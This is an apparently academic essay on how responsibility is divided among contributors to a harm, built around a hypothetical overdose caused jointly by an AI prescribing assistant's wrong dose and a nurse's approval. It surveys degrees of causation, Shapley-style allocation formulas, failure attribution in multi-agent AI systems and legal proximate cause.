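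Measuring responsibility by necessity also brings back dilution. If two companies each dump ten units, neither act is necessary, and if a third does the same, each act is even further from necessary. The first company would then become less responsible because another company also polluted. But its ten units remain sufficient however many others join in, provided the chemicals do not interact. If another company's waste neutralised half of the first company's, the first company's contribution really would be smaller.

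The defenders also have to explain why the other answers are tempting. When a thousand companies pollute a river, pollution starts to look normal and becomes harder to resist, which may partly excuse each company without reducing its contribution. In Hardy Victim, each assassin could have saved the victim single-handedly and may deserve extra blame for not doing so. The assassins in Two Assassins contributed more but lacked that ability, so the two cases differ in more than contribution, and Proportionality does not rank them.

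This explains well why the puzzle is hard, but it does not make the nurse's case easier to decide. The nurse's approval was not sufficient to cause the overdose, which counts in the nurse's favour, but the nurse could have prevented the overdose alone, which counts against. The defence gives no way to weigh these two considerations against each other.

### Responsibility without degrees of causation

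In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) agrees that causation comes in degrees but denies that responsibility is proportionate to the degree of causation. Demirtas tests six ways of measuring causal contribution and, for each, describes wrongdoers or wrongs that seem equally blameworthy although the contributions differ.

| Measure of contribution | Case in which the contributions differ |
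|---|---|
| Energy transferred | One murder takes ten units of energy and another takes twenty |
| Share of the energy needed | Two people push a victim off a cliff, one supplying a third of the force and the other two-thirds |
| Portion of the outcome that depends on the person | Two people make a defamatory video and arbitrarily use more of one person's material |
| How hard the person would be to replace | Only one gang member could have planned the kidnapping of a well-guarded victim, but several could have planned another victim's |
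| How far the timing and manner of the outcome depend on the act | Two people press buttons to kill a victim, but only one button affects when and how the victim dies |
| How much the act raised the probability of the outcome | A murderer gives one victim a poison that kills 65 per cent of the time and another victim one that kills 95 per cent of the time, and both die |

The cliff is a problem for the view that the company with nine units of waste is more responsible than the company with one. Demirtas would look for a difference in what the contributors knew or cared about. If Suzy bakes a birthday cake and Billy only puts cherries on top, Suzy seems to deserve more praise, but she probably also cares more about the friend whose birthday it is. If Billy works just as hard but a demon keeps undoing his work until only the cherries are left, the two seem equally praiseworthy. A company that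 dumps nine units may likewise seem worse because it knowingly takes a bigger risk.

The philosopher Talbert also separates blame from results, arguing that neither outcomes nor the causal links between acts and outcomes can make someone blameworthy. On views like these, a nurse who carelessly approves ten times the right dose is equally blameworthy whether the patient is injured or a colleague stops the pump in time. Many people would find that hard to accept, but it allows us to judge blame without working out whose contribution was larger.

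Baron and colleagues want to do without degrees of causation. They discuss an example of Sartorio's in which three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid. All of the first person's liquid pollutes a lake, the second person's evaporates completely, and a single drop of the third person's reaches the water. The first person seems more culpable than the third. Baron and colleagues point out that we can explain this by saying that the first person caused more pollution, without saying that the first person was more of a cause of the pollution.

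A death does not come in amounts, so that reply will not always work. But people who say that one killer was "more of a cause" than another must have something in mind, such as who did more of the planning or whose act was closer to being necessary. Baron and colleagues suggest basing responsibility directly on that feature, without appealing to degrees of causation. They also doubt that surveys show people believe in such degrees. When researchers ask how far one thing caused another, participants give middling answers but tend to be less confident in them, so they may be expressing doubt about whether it was a cause at all.

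Their stronger argument is that no single measure could do everything people want from degrees of causation. They illustrate this with their own paper. Suppose one author had the idea without which the paper might not exist, another spent the most hours on it, mainly on work anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. It is pointless to ask who contributed most without specifying whether that means ideas, hours or words.

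Combining the measures into an overall ranking doesn't solve the problem. Baron and colleagues adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences, with measures of contribution in place of voters. They ask for a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It works for any set of rankings that the measures might give.
2. If every measure puts one cause above another, the overall ranking does too.
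3. The overall order of two causes depends only on how the measures rank those two, and not on how either compares with a third.
4. No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all four conditions. Baron and colleagues conclude that the best response is to accept that some causes cannot be ranked against each other overall. If so, there may be no answer to whether the nurse or the developer was more of a cause of the overdose, even for someone who knows every fact about it.

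The theorem applies to rankings, so a common scale for all the measures might avoid it, but it is hard to imagine a scale that measures both ideas and hours. A more serious worry is that responsibility itself might have no overall ranking. Baron and colleagues reply that people do not usually add moral, legal and other kinds of responsibility together. But moral responsibility alone may combine control, knowledge and contribution. If it does, some questions about who is more to blame may have no answer either.

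### The assistant as cause or background

Cut-point dependence remains even if blame has no fixed total. Zimmerman points out that every act relies on other conditions. Supporters of the contribution view reply that a second bullet is a cause of the victim's death, whereas the absence of a wall is only a background condition. How responsible someone is can therefore depend on which events belong to the background.

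In the dosing case, an inquiry could treat the wrong recommendation as part of the nurse's working conditions, along with the supply of medicine and a functioning pump. Under those conditions the nurse's approval was enough to cause the overdose, so the nurse fully caused it, like the lone assassin. If the inquiry instead treats the recommendation as a cause, the approval was one of two events that together were enough to cause the overdose. The nurse then merely contributed to it and is less responsible, although the events are the same.

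An early stopping point can have this effect without anyone noticing. A ward manager who looks back only as far as the approval will probably treat whatever was already on the screen as background.

Zimmerman avoids the problem by treating causation as all or nothing, so the nurse is a cause either way. Demirtas and Talbert avoid it because they do not base blame on causal contributions. The problem remains for anyone who thinks people are less responsible for harms they only contributed to.

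### Chains and groups

The division into causes and background also affects how responsible people at the start of a chain seem. Suppose someone plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, and the bomb kills the enemy. In a second version, the fuse fizzles out, but a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible in the second version. This need not be because the passer-by has taken over some of the responsibility, since the bomber also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot take over responsibility.

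The contribution view explains this better. Lighting the fuse was enough to kill the victim only in the first version. So responsibility does not run out along a chain, and people at both ends can be fully responsible for the same death.

Whether a cause was "enough" depends on what investigators take for granted, which tends to be whatever is normal. If a passenger breaks a leg jumping from a recklessly driven car in fear for their life, the driver's recklessness was enough to cause the injury, because jumping is a normal response. Similarly, if busy nurses normally trust the screen, the developer's untested release was enough to cause the overdose. But if nurses normally catch errors of this size, the release only contributed, and the nurse's lapse resembles the relit fuse.

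The person at the end of the chain is not automatically less responsible because somebody earlier set things up. A villain might send a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it and kill the villain's real target. The bystander would act for the same reason as if the trolley had run away by accident, and would be just as responsible for the death. If the villain had hypnotised the bystander into pulling the lever, the bystander would not be responsible, because they would not have acted for reasons of their own. Most approvals in a hospital probably fall between these two cases. A nurse who has learned to click through hundreds of prompts is acting on reasons to a lesser degree than one who weighs up each recommendation, whether or not the designer of the prompts is to blame for the habit.

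An organisation can also be responsible for an act without its members being any less responsible. If a member of a terrorist group kills someone to further its aims, the group may be responsible as well. If the group had secretly expelled the killer beforehand, it might not be responsible, but the killer's responsibility would be the same. Likewise, a hospital's responsibility for an overdose does not reduce the nurse's, and it does not have to be divided among the staff.

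Sometimes an organisation seems responsible although none of its members is. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after setting off with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but the judge threw the cases out because the company's internal communications were so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew ferries had sailed with open doors before. An inquiry that goes further back might still find people responsible for letting communications get so bad. Where the inquiry stops therefore determines whether any individual seems responsible, even without the assumption that there is a fixed total of blame to divide.

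### Looking for a rule

A principled rule for separating causes from background conditions would make much of this dependence harmless, because an inquiry that cut in the wrong place would be mistaken. David Lewis declined to say anything about such "principles of invidious discrimination", in a passage that Bebb and Beebee quote in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. Franklin-Hall writes in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that most philosophers have thought the choice depends on practical interests. Franklin-Hall thinks that a principled answer is possible, based on a trade-off between how abstract and how stable an explanation is.

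Psychologists have at least found patterns in how people choose among causes. Bebb and Beebee describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, who told 18 students about a receptionist's desk from which administrative assistants may take pens but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist then has no pen to take down an important message. On average, the students agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had, although the problem depended equally on both. Many later studies have confirmed that people pick out causes that break a rule, and several have found that people also pick out statistically unusual ones.

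Perhaps abnormal events are causes and normal ones are background. Mackie thought the choice between cause and background was generally arbitrary, but made an exception for judgements of responsibility in a 1955 article, writing that the choice in those cases depends on "our moral expectations, our views about what is normal and proper".

This rule works well for the original dosing story. Hospitals normally have medicine in stock, so the supply is background. A product for calculating doses is not supposed to get them wrong by a factor of ten, so the recommendation is a cause. The approval is a cause too if a careful nurse would have questioned the dose. In that case, the nurse contributed to the overdose but did not fully cause it. The manager who stopped at the approval was wrong to treat the recommendation as background.

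The rule becomes less useful when an AI system's mistakes are common knowledge, because "normal" can mean statistically typical, working as designed, or permitted by the relevant rules. Suppose the hospital knows that one recommendation in fifty is wrong and employs the nurse to catch the bad ones. A wrong recommendation is then typical but still a malfunction, so it is background under the first meaning and a cause under the second.

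Even whether something is statistically rare depends on what it is compared with. Bebb and Beebee discuss imaginary scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is rare, who watch a forest fire on Earth and conclude that oxygen caused it. Similarly, tenfold errors might be rare among all the assistant's recommendations but common among those that require converting from decilitres.

Rules about who must check what are even easier to change. A vendor can write in its manual that a clinician must verify every dose, and a hospital can tell nurses to treat recommendations as drafts. If such rules determine what counts as normal, the vendor and the hospital can move the assistant's errors into the background before anyone is hurt, without making the assistant safer. Counting only fair rules would require people to decide first whether it is fair to expect a nurse to catch every error,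 which is much of what they were arguing about.

In a related complaint, Bernstein argues that theories of causation that include norms fit people's moral judgements only because those judgements went into them. Supporters of the contribution view can answer that norms only settle which question people are asking when they ask for the cause, much as a speaker's location settles what "it is raining here" means, and that the facts still settle the answer. That keeps causation objective, but two inquiries with different norms will still reach different conclusions about how responsible the nurse is.

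Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that people single out causes systematically and often for a purpose, but finds several candidates for that purpose. People may be trying to identify the best place to intervene, or they may be looking for causes that strike a balance between being necessary and being sufficient. The two aims often lead people to the same cause, but Woodward finds at least one case in which they do not. People's choices also depend on how the causes combine. When an outcome needs two events, people favour the more abnormal one, but when either event would have been enough, they favour the more normal one.

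In the dosing case, the best place to intervene also depends on who intervenes, since the developer can repair the conversion but the hospital can only switch the dose check back on. Knowing where each could best intervene doesn't establish how responsible the nurse was. The available rules can therefore correct some bad cuts, but they don't settle the hard cases.

### Responsibility and compensation

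Compensation differs from blame because it has a fixed total. If the overdose costs the patient £90,000 in lost earnings and care, the payments for that loss should total £90,000. When the developer pays more, the hospital can pay less. Percentages therefore make sense in a verdict, and Nguyen and colleagues could sensibly ask mock jurors for shares that added up to a hundred. Philosophers still disagree about whether what one party owes should depend on how responsible the others are.

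Responsibility, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. The developer, the hospital and the nurse could each be fully responsible for the injury, or each only partly responsible, and the patient's loss would be the same. If the developer pays the whole £90,000, the others owe the patient nothing more for that loss, but they are just as responsible as before.

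## How calculated shares change when contributors are merged or split

A court that divides £90,000 between a developer, a hospital and a nurse needs percentages, even if moral responsibility has no fixed total. Engineers who repair faulty systems also want to know which part contributed most. Both can use formulas that calculate shares from facts about what would have happened if things had gone differently. But every formula needs a list of contributors, and changing the list can change the nurse's share even if nothing about the nurse has changed.

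### Adding mistakes one at a time

In a simple method, the investigator first imagines the events without any mistakes. The investigator then adds the real mistakes one by one and assigns each contributor the difference its mistake makes when it is added.

With only the assistant and the nurse counted, the original dosing case scores 1 if there is an overdose and 0 otherwise. If the investigator adds the wrong recommendation first, the score stays at 0, because a careful nurse would reject it. Adding the careless approval then raises the score to 1, so the nurse gets all the responsibility. In the opposite order, the careless approval does no harm while the recommendation is right, so the score rises only when the wrong recommendation is added, and the assistant gets all the responsibility. Under joint causation, then, all the responsibility goes to whichever contributor is added last.

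Under overdetermination, the contributor added first gets all the blame. When the assistant and the nurse each send the pump an order that is sufficient by itself to cause the harm, the mistake the investigator adds first raises the score to 1, and the other adds nothing.

Using the actual sequence of events doesn't help. The two orders reached the pump at the same instant, so they have no sequence. In the original case, the nurse acted last and would get all the blame, which is roughly what the ward manager concludes by looking back only as far as the approval.

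### Averaging over every sequence

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation that does not depend on any one sequence. A contributor's Shapley value is the average difference it makes over all possible sequences. With n contributors, the value for contributor i is the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of

[s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of contributors in S, and v(S) is the score if only the members of S make their mistakes. The fraction in front is the proportion of sequences in which exactly the members of S come before i.

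With two contributors there are two sequences. The nurse's contribution is 1 in one sequence and 0 in the other, so the nurse's value is 1/2 under both joint causation and overdetermination.

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses the method to explain changes in data, lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

1. The values add up to the whole outcome.
2. Contributors who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
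3. A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing.
4. If an investigator adds two scores together, each contributor's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.

Researchers already use the Shapley value to measure responsibility outside ethics. For instance, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) discusses measures of how responsible each fact in a database is for the answer to a query.

Now suppose the investigator lists the model and the calculator separately. Each was necessary for the assistant's error, because the dose would have been right if the model had used litres or the calculator had recognised decilitres. The three contributors can be ordered in six ways, and in each order one contributor's mistake brings about the overdose.

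| Sequence | Decisive if the assistant and the nurse are both necessary | Decisive if either is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Model, calculator, nurse | Nurse | Calculator |
| Calculator, model, nurse | Nurse | Model |
| Model, nurse, calculator | Calculator | Nurse |
| Calculator, nurse, model | Model | Nurse |
| Nurse, model, calculator | Calculator | Nurse |
| Nurse, calculator, model | Model | Nurse |

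Under joint causation, the nurse is decisive in two of the six sequences, so the nurse's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under overdetermination, the nurse is decisive in four, so the share rises to 2/3, and the model and the calculator get 1/6 each because neither can cause the overdose alone.

The effect grows with the number of parts. If an investigator divides the assistant into k parts that are all necessary for its error, the nurse's share is 1/(k + 1) under joint causation and k/(k + 1) under overdetermination. With nine parts, which a software engineer could easily find in a prescribing assistant, the nurse's share is 10 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

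Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same effect in schemes that pay people for training data. If a model needs data from both A and B, each earns 1/2. If A splits its data between two names and the model needs all three sets, each name earns 1/3, so A earns 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no scheme can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by inventing names.

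The incentives are different when the shares are blame. Under joint causation, the vendor would want an inquiry to treat its product as a single contributor, while the nurse's lawyer would want each of the product's components counted separately. Under overdetermination, each would want the opposite.

The first two of the four conditions explain why the nurse's share has to change under joint causation. When the model, the calculator and the nurse are all listed and necessary, they are interchangeable for scoring purposes. Any rule that gives interchangeable contributors equal shares of a fixed total must give each of them 1/3. To keep the nurse's share at 1/2, an investigator has to give up either the fixed total or the equal treatment.

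Shares can still depend on how contributors are split even when they don't have to add up to 1. The Banzhaf value averages the difference a contributor makes over all groups of the other contributors, rather than over all sequences, and its results need not add up to 1. In the joint case, splitting the assistant into the model and the calculator gives each of them 1/4, so the assistant's total is still 1/2, but the nurse's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

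Someone could accept both 1/2 and 1/3 as correct, each relative to its own list. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) similarly limits its Shapley-based measure to comparing contributors within one model, not results across models. This position is consistent, but a court has to order one payment, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer either list.

### Counting changes

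In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern assign degrees of responsibility that need not add up to a fixed total. They use the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause and give each cause a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1.

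In the original dosing case, the overdose already depends on the nurse, so k is 0 and the nurse's degree is 1. The assistant's degree is also 1. Splitting the assistant into the model and the calculator gives three contributors with a degree of 1 each, so the nurse's degree does not change.

Under overdetermination, the overdose depends on the nurse only if the assistant's order is corrected. That takes one change, so the nurse's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Splitting the assistant into a model and a calculator leaves the nurse's degree at 1/2, because correcting either one is enough to correct the order.

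A different kind of split does affect the degree. Suppose the assistant consists of two prescribing programs, and each independently sends the pump the same wrong order as the nurse. The investigator now has to change both programs before the overdose depends on the nurse, so the nurse's degree falls to 1/3. If the investigator had treated the assistant as one thing to change, the degree would have stayed at 1/2.

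| How the investigator lists the assistant | Nurse's Shapley value: both necessary | Nurse's Shapley value: either sufficient | Nurse's degree: both necessary | Nurse's degree: either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two parts, both necessary for its error | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two programs, each sufficient for its error | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

("Both necessary" and "either sufficient" in the headings refer to the assistant as a whole and the nurse.)

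Some researchers regard numbers that add up to more than 1 as a mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. If an investigator tests each step while leaving the other wrong, each will appear fully responsible, for a total of about 2. If the investigator reruns the other step instead, it will usually go right, and both steps will appear to have almost no effect. The paper calls the total of 2 double-counting and prefers the Shapley value, which assigns half to each step. Avoiding double-counting is a good reason for that choice if the aim is to divide a bill. But if each assassin can be fully responsible for the same death, as Zimmerman thought, a total of 2 isn't double-counting.

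The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that someone thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

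Suppose the nurse in the original case believes that one recommendation in fifty is dangerously wrong. If the nurse approves a dose without checking it, the nurse's degree of blame for an overdose is 1/50. If the investigator instead uses what the nurse should have known, and a careful nurse would have recognised the dose as wrong, the degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice between these two standards to lawyers. They also say that their definitions ignore intentions and what else a person could have done, both of which matter morally.

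### Fixing the groups in advance

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, keeps the fixed total but does not treat every contributor separately. The investigator first sorts the contributors into groups. As *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains, the calculation then gives each group a Shapley value as if it were a single contributor, and divides that value among the group's members according to their Shapley values within the group.

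This is the same as averaging only over sequences in which members of a group are adjacent. If the model and the calculator form one group and the nurse another, the two sequences with the nurse in the middle drop out of the table above. The nurse is decisive in two of the remaining four, whether the assistant and the nurse were both necessary or either was sufficient, so the nurse's share is 1/2 and the model and the calculator get 1/4 each. However many parts the investigator finds inside the assistant, their shares add up to 1/2. *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls this the quotient game property and notes that a version of the Owen value based on Banzhaf's formula lacks it.

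The shares still depend on how the investigator groups the contributors. Suppose the hospital wrote the calculator itself and bought only the model. An investigator who groups by organisation would put the calculator with the nurse. Under joint causation, the vendor's model then gets 1/2 and the nurse 1/4. Under overdetermination, the nurse gets 3/4, the calculator 1/4 and the model nothing, because the hospital's group could have caused the overdose alone and the model could not.

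Burnat and Davidson recommend grouping by evidence, for example by treating near-identical files as one contribution whatever names people register them under. They point out that such evidence can't reveal a provider who splits a collection into parts with nothing in common, and that a scheme would then need other evidence, such as links between accounts. Investigators of a medical accident have an easier task because they can look up who sold which component. But grouping by ownership, function or physical location may produce different groups, all of which may be accurate.

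### Choosing what to put in the model

All these measures begin with a causal model, and the choice of model can affect whether something is a cause at all. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that once someone has chosen the variables, the equations describing the effects of changing them are an objective matter, but there may be no uniquely right set of variables. They imagine experts who could agree about every equation yet explain a car crash differently: a traffic engineer blames the design of the road, a sociologist the pub nearby, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up.

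In the pre-emption version of the dosing case, the assistant and the nurse each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the model leaves out which order the pump carried out. If the model includes it, the nurse's degree is 0 and the assistant's is 1.

Even the assistant's degree of 1 is open to dispute, because to reach it the investigator has to imagine that the assistant sends nothing, the nurse sends an order, and the pump still doesn't carry it out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle, and suggest that such a combination may be too unreasonable to consider. If the investigator rules it out, the assistant's degree goes back to 1/2.

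Halpern and Hitchcock don't conclude that any model will do. They offer several guidelines:

- A model that is supposed to show which of two events caused a harm must include something that differs according to the answer, such as the pump's log or the side from which a bullet entered.
- Different variables should not describe logically related events. An investigator therefore can't list "the assistant erred" and "the model and the calculator erred" as separate causes.
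- If a verdict stays the same as the investigator adds more and more detail, that is a strong reason to accept it. If it keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object to stopping at any particular model.

These rule out some bad models, but they don't always settle how finely to divide the assistant, and small additions can change which events count as causes. In an example about a doorbell, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) adds a variable that only combines two existing ones. The new model is logically equivalent to the old one, but under one version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event that was a cause in the old model is no longer a cause in the new one.

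McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that the dependence goes deeper, because a model is accurate only relative to a range of possibilities. Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Whether a model that makes redness the cause is accurate depends on which colours the chip could have been. If it could only have been scarlet or cyan, any red chip would have made her peck, and the model is accurate. If it could have been any colour, she would not have pecked at a crimson one, and the model is inaccurate. This is awkward for theories that count one event as a cause of another whenever at least one suitable model represents it that way, since they would have to accept that redness caused the peck.

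A similar argument could arise in the dosing case if the calculator handles every unit correctly except decilitres, and the vendor says that the hospital's use of a non-standard unit caused the overdose. The vendor's description is accurate if the hospital's records use only litres and decilitres, because any non-standard unit would then have led to the same error. It is inaccurate if the records could have used other units, because many non-standard entries would then have been harmless. The vendor's description also draws attention to the hospital's record-keeping, whereas "the calculator misread decilitres" draws attention to the missing tests.

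Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, tries to make causal verdicts less dependent on the model. Gallow objects that under earlier theories, adding or removing an inessential variable, such as an extra step on the path between two events, can change the verdict. The new theory starts from production, in which an unbroken process links cause to effect and every stage departs from its normal or resting state. Production also depends on which steps the model includes, so Gallow weakens it until removing an inessential variable no longer changes the verdict, and calls the result causation.

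The theory needs information about which states are normal because equations alone can't distinguish some very different cases. For example, if a falling boulder makes a hiker jump aside and survive, nobody would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, yet Gallow shows that cases like this can have the same equations as a standard case of pre-emption. Gallow accepts that such a theory is incomplete without an independent account of what is normal, and works with simple diagrams of neurons, in which resting is normal and firing is not. It's much harder to say whether a dose check that the hospital switched off months ago is in its normal state.

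Gallow's theory also does not solve McDonald's problem. After removing every inessential variable, an investigator still has to decide what else could have happened. Even if the theory succeeded completely, it would show only whether the nurse was a cause. The nurse is a cause in every row of the Shapley calculations above, but the nurse's share ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

### How recent tools choose

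Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid shares when they assign responsibility for a particular error. They object that methods based on Shapley values and actual causation tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task, and that they judge an AI by actual probabilities instead of by the standards it ought to meet. Their framework covers systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it is not. It asks whether a human working without the AI would have made the same error:

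- If not, the error was avoidable. Responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism.
- If so, the error was inevitable. Responsibility goes to the human if the AI flagged the case, and to the AI and the designer if it did not.

Splitting the AI into parts can't dilute the human's responsibility under this rule, because the rule doesn't divide responsibility into shares. But the rule fits the original dosing case badly. If the nurse would have worked out the right dose alone, the rule counts the error as avoidable and holds the AI and the designer responsible, but not the nurse. This is true even if the nurse had plenty of time and approved an obviously dangerous dose. The framework also treats the AI as able to bear responsibility, and doesn't explain how to assign responsibility in settings where the AI can't bear it.

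When a team of AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks, gives a wrong answer, engineers face a simpler version of the problem. They want to find the agent and the step responsible, which is called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems for their Who&When benchmark. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a log contains several, they choose the earliest.

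In the dosing case, this rule selects the assistant, because correcting either the recommendation or the approval would have prevented the overdose, and the recommendation came first. The result is the same however careless the nurse was. The definition also favours early steps because it allows the investigator to adjust everything after the corrected step "to ensure correctness", so fixing an early mistake can also remove an unrelated later one.

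*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different rule, which selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. The wrong recommendation did not make the overdose inevitable, because the nurse could still have rejected it. The approval made it inevitable, so this rule selects the nurse. Engineers who read the same log and agreed about what happened would still name different culprits if they used different rules. If the nurse had only a few seconds for each approval, the engineers might also disagree about whether rejection was feasible.

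The earliest-error rule has a practical justification. *DCFA* (2026) describes the decisive error as the most actionable point for repairing a failure. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one log may qualify as decisive, and human experts often disagree. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them and reaching a consensus.

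Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reject the search for a single culprit. They asked three experts to examine 289 logs independently and mark every step that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. In one illustration, an analyst who expects the agents to begin with a web search faults a different step from an analyst who accepts their starting with code. Some of the disagreement may come from oversights or from the experts' different thresholds, but ranking steps by how many experts marked them at least keeps it visible.

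Scores for automated methods measure agreement with labels that follow the earliest-error convention, so a model that named the nurse's approval in the dosing case would score zero on it. The best method in 2025 identified the labelled step in 14.2 per cent of cases. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on Who&When, and the best results were 52.4 per cent on short logs and 39.3 per cent on long ones. They also found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of small models could locate the step much more often than the models themselves did when asked.

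*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) grades each party's responsibility instead of picking one culprit. Its system is for groups of robots, AI agents and human supervisors, and it records every command with its author's digital signature. It then calculates a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for each party, so two parties who each send a sufficient command get 1/2 each. Du and Chen say that these grades are not shares and need not add up to 1. They also prove that a party can't change its grade by dividing its output into more or fewer messages. The proof covers only how a single party divides its own output, so it may still matter whether two redundant programs from the same vendor count as one party or two.

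A party can get a high grade without deserving blame. For example, a saboteur can program an agent to send a harmful command only if an innocent agent's message is present. The harm then depends on that message, so the innocent agent gets a grade of 1. Audita therefore finds a party culpable only if it also breached a duty that applied to it. This protects the innocent agent, but a vendor could influence the verdict by helping to write the list of duties, just as it could by writing a manual.

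### Contributions that cannot be separated

Every method so far assumes that someone can say which contribution belongs to whom. That is reasonable when the assistant sends a recommendation and the nurse clicks a button, but less so when a doctor and an assistant spend an hour drafting a treatment plan together. The assistant suggests a goal, the doctor narrows it, the assistant proposes a schedule that fits, and the doctor types the final version.

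Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this "contribution dissolution". A person may write every sentence of a document whose central idea came from an AI, or an AI may write most of a document that only carries out the person's plan. Readers can't tell from the result which happened. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics. If an AI proves one lemma in a human's proof, the authors can report that. After a long exchange, the parts may be too intertwined to trace to their origins, and the authors may do better to describe each side's role in the paper as a whole.

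Better records would solve part of the problem, because contributions that look inseparable in the finished document may be partly separable in the log of the conversation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that breaks a collaboration's goals into requirements and identifies who stated each one and who influenced the other side to state it. Seeing this analysis changed how ten users viewed their own contributions and the AI's.

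Even a complete log would not contain all the information needed to apply the formulas. To calculate a Shapley value for the doctor, an investigator must know what would have happened if the doctor had made mistakes and the assistant had not. But the doctor's later decisions were responses to the assistant's suggestions. Without those suggestions, the doctor would have made different decisions, and perhaps different mistakes. The investigator could rerun the assistant many times, but would have to guess what the doctor would have done.

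Ye's main argument holds whether or not anyone can trace the contributions, because even a perfect trace would not settle whether a contribution was legitimate or who must answer for the harm. Ye gives the example of a reviewer of scientific papers who submits an objection that an AI wrote. The objection's origin matters little if the reviewer has assessed it independently and can defend it. But if the reviewer can't explain it, nobody vouches for the judgment, however well the software has documented its origin.

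Ye therefore proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where a named person must be able to explain a decision, endorse it, answer challenges to it and take responsibility for correcting it. In the treatment plan, the hospital could require this for the choice of drug and the final dose without asking who first suggested either. The proposal comes from a short position paper that gives two illustrative cases and does not test whether checkpoints work. Checkpoints could also leave even more of the blame with a nurse who must sign for every dose without time to check it.

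## Proximate cause and other rules for how far back to trace a harm

Judges had to decide how far back to trace a harm long before anyone built an AI system. Francis Bacon gave the reason in 1596: "It were infinite for the law to consider the causes of causes". The British judges Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) explain in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* that Bacon's solution was to look only at the immediate cause. In the dosing case, that would be the nurse's approval. Courts gave up this solution in the nineteenth century but have never fully agreed on a replacement.

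Courts in English-speaking countries usually first ask whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, normally by applying the but-for test. Far too many things pass this test. For example, Michael Moore notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. So courts then ask whether the conduct was also a proximate cause, meaning a factual cause close enough to the harm, in some sense, to ground liability. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, calls this second stage "scope of liability", which is a clearer name.

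### Proving what would have happened

To apply the but-for test, a court has to work out what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. Suppose the patient sues the hospital for switching off the dose check. The patient's lawyers must show that a warning would have stopped the nurse, but a nurse who clicks through hundreds of prompts might have clicked through that one too. In a similar case that Moore describes, the defendant destroys a tug's life preserver, and a crew member later falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can be sure that anyone would have thrown the preserver in time, or far enough.

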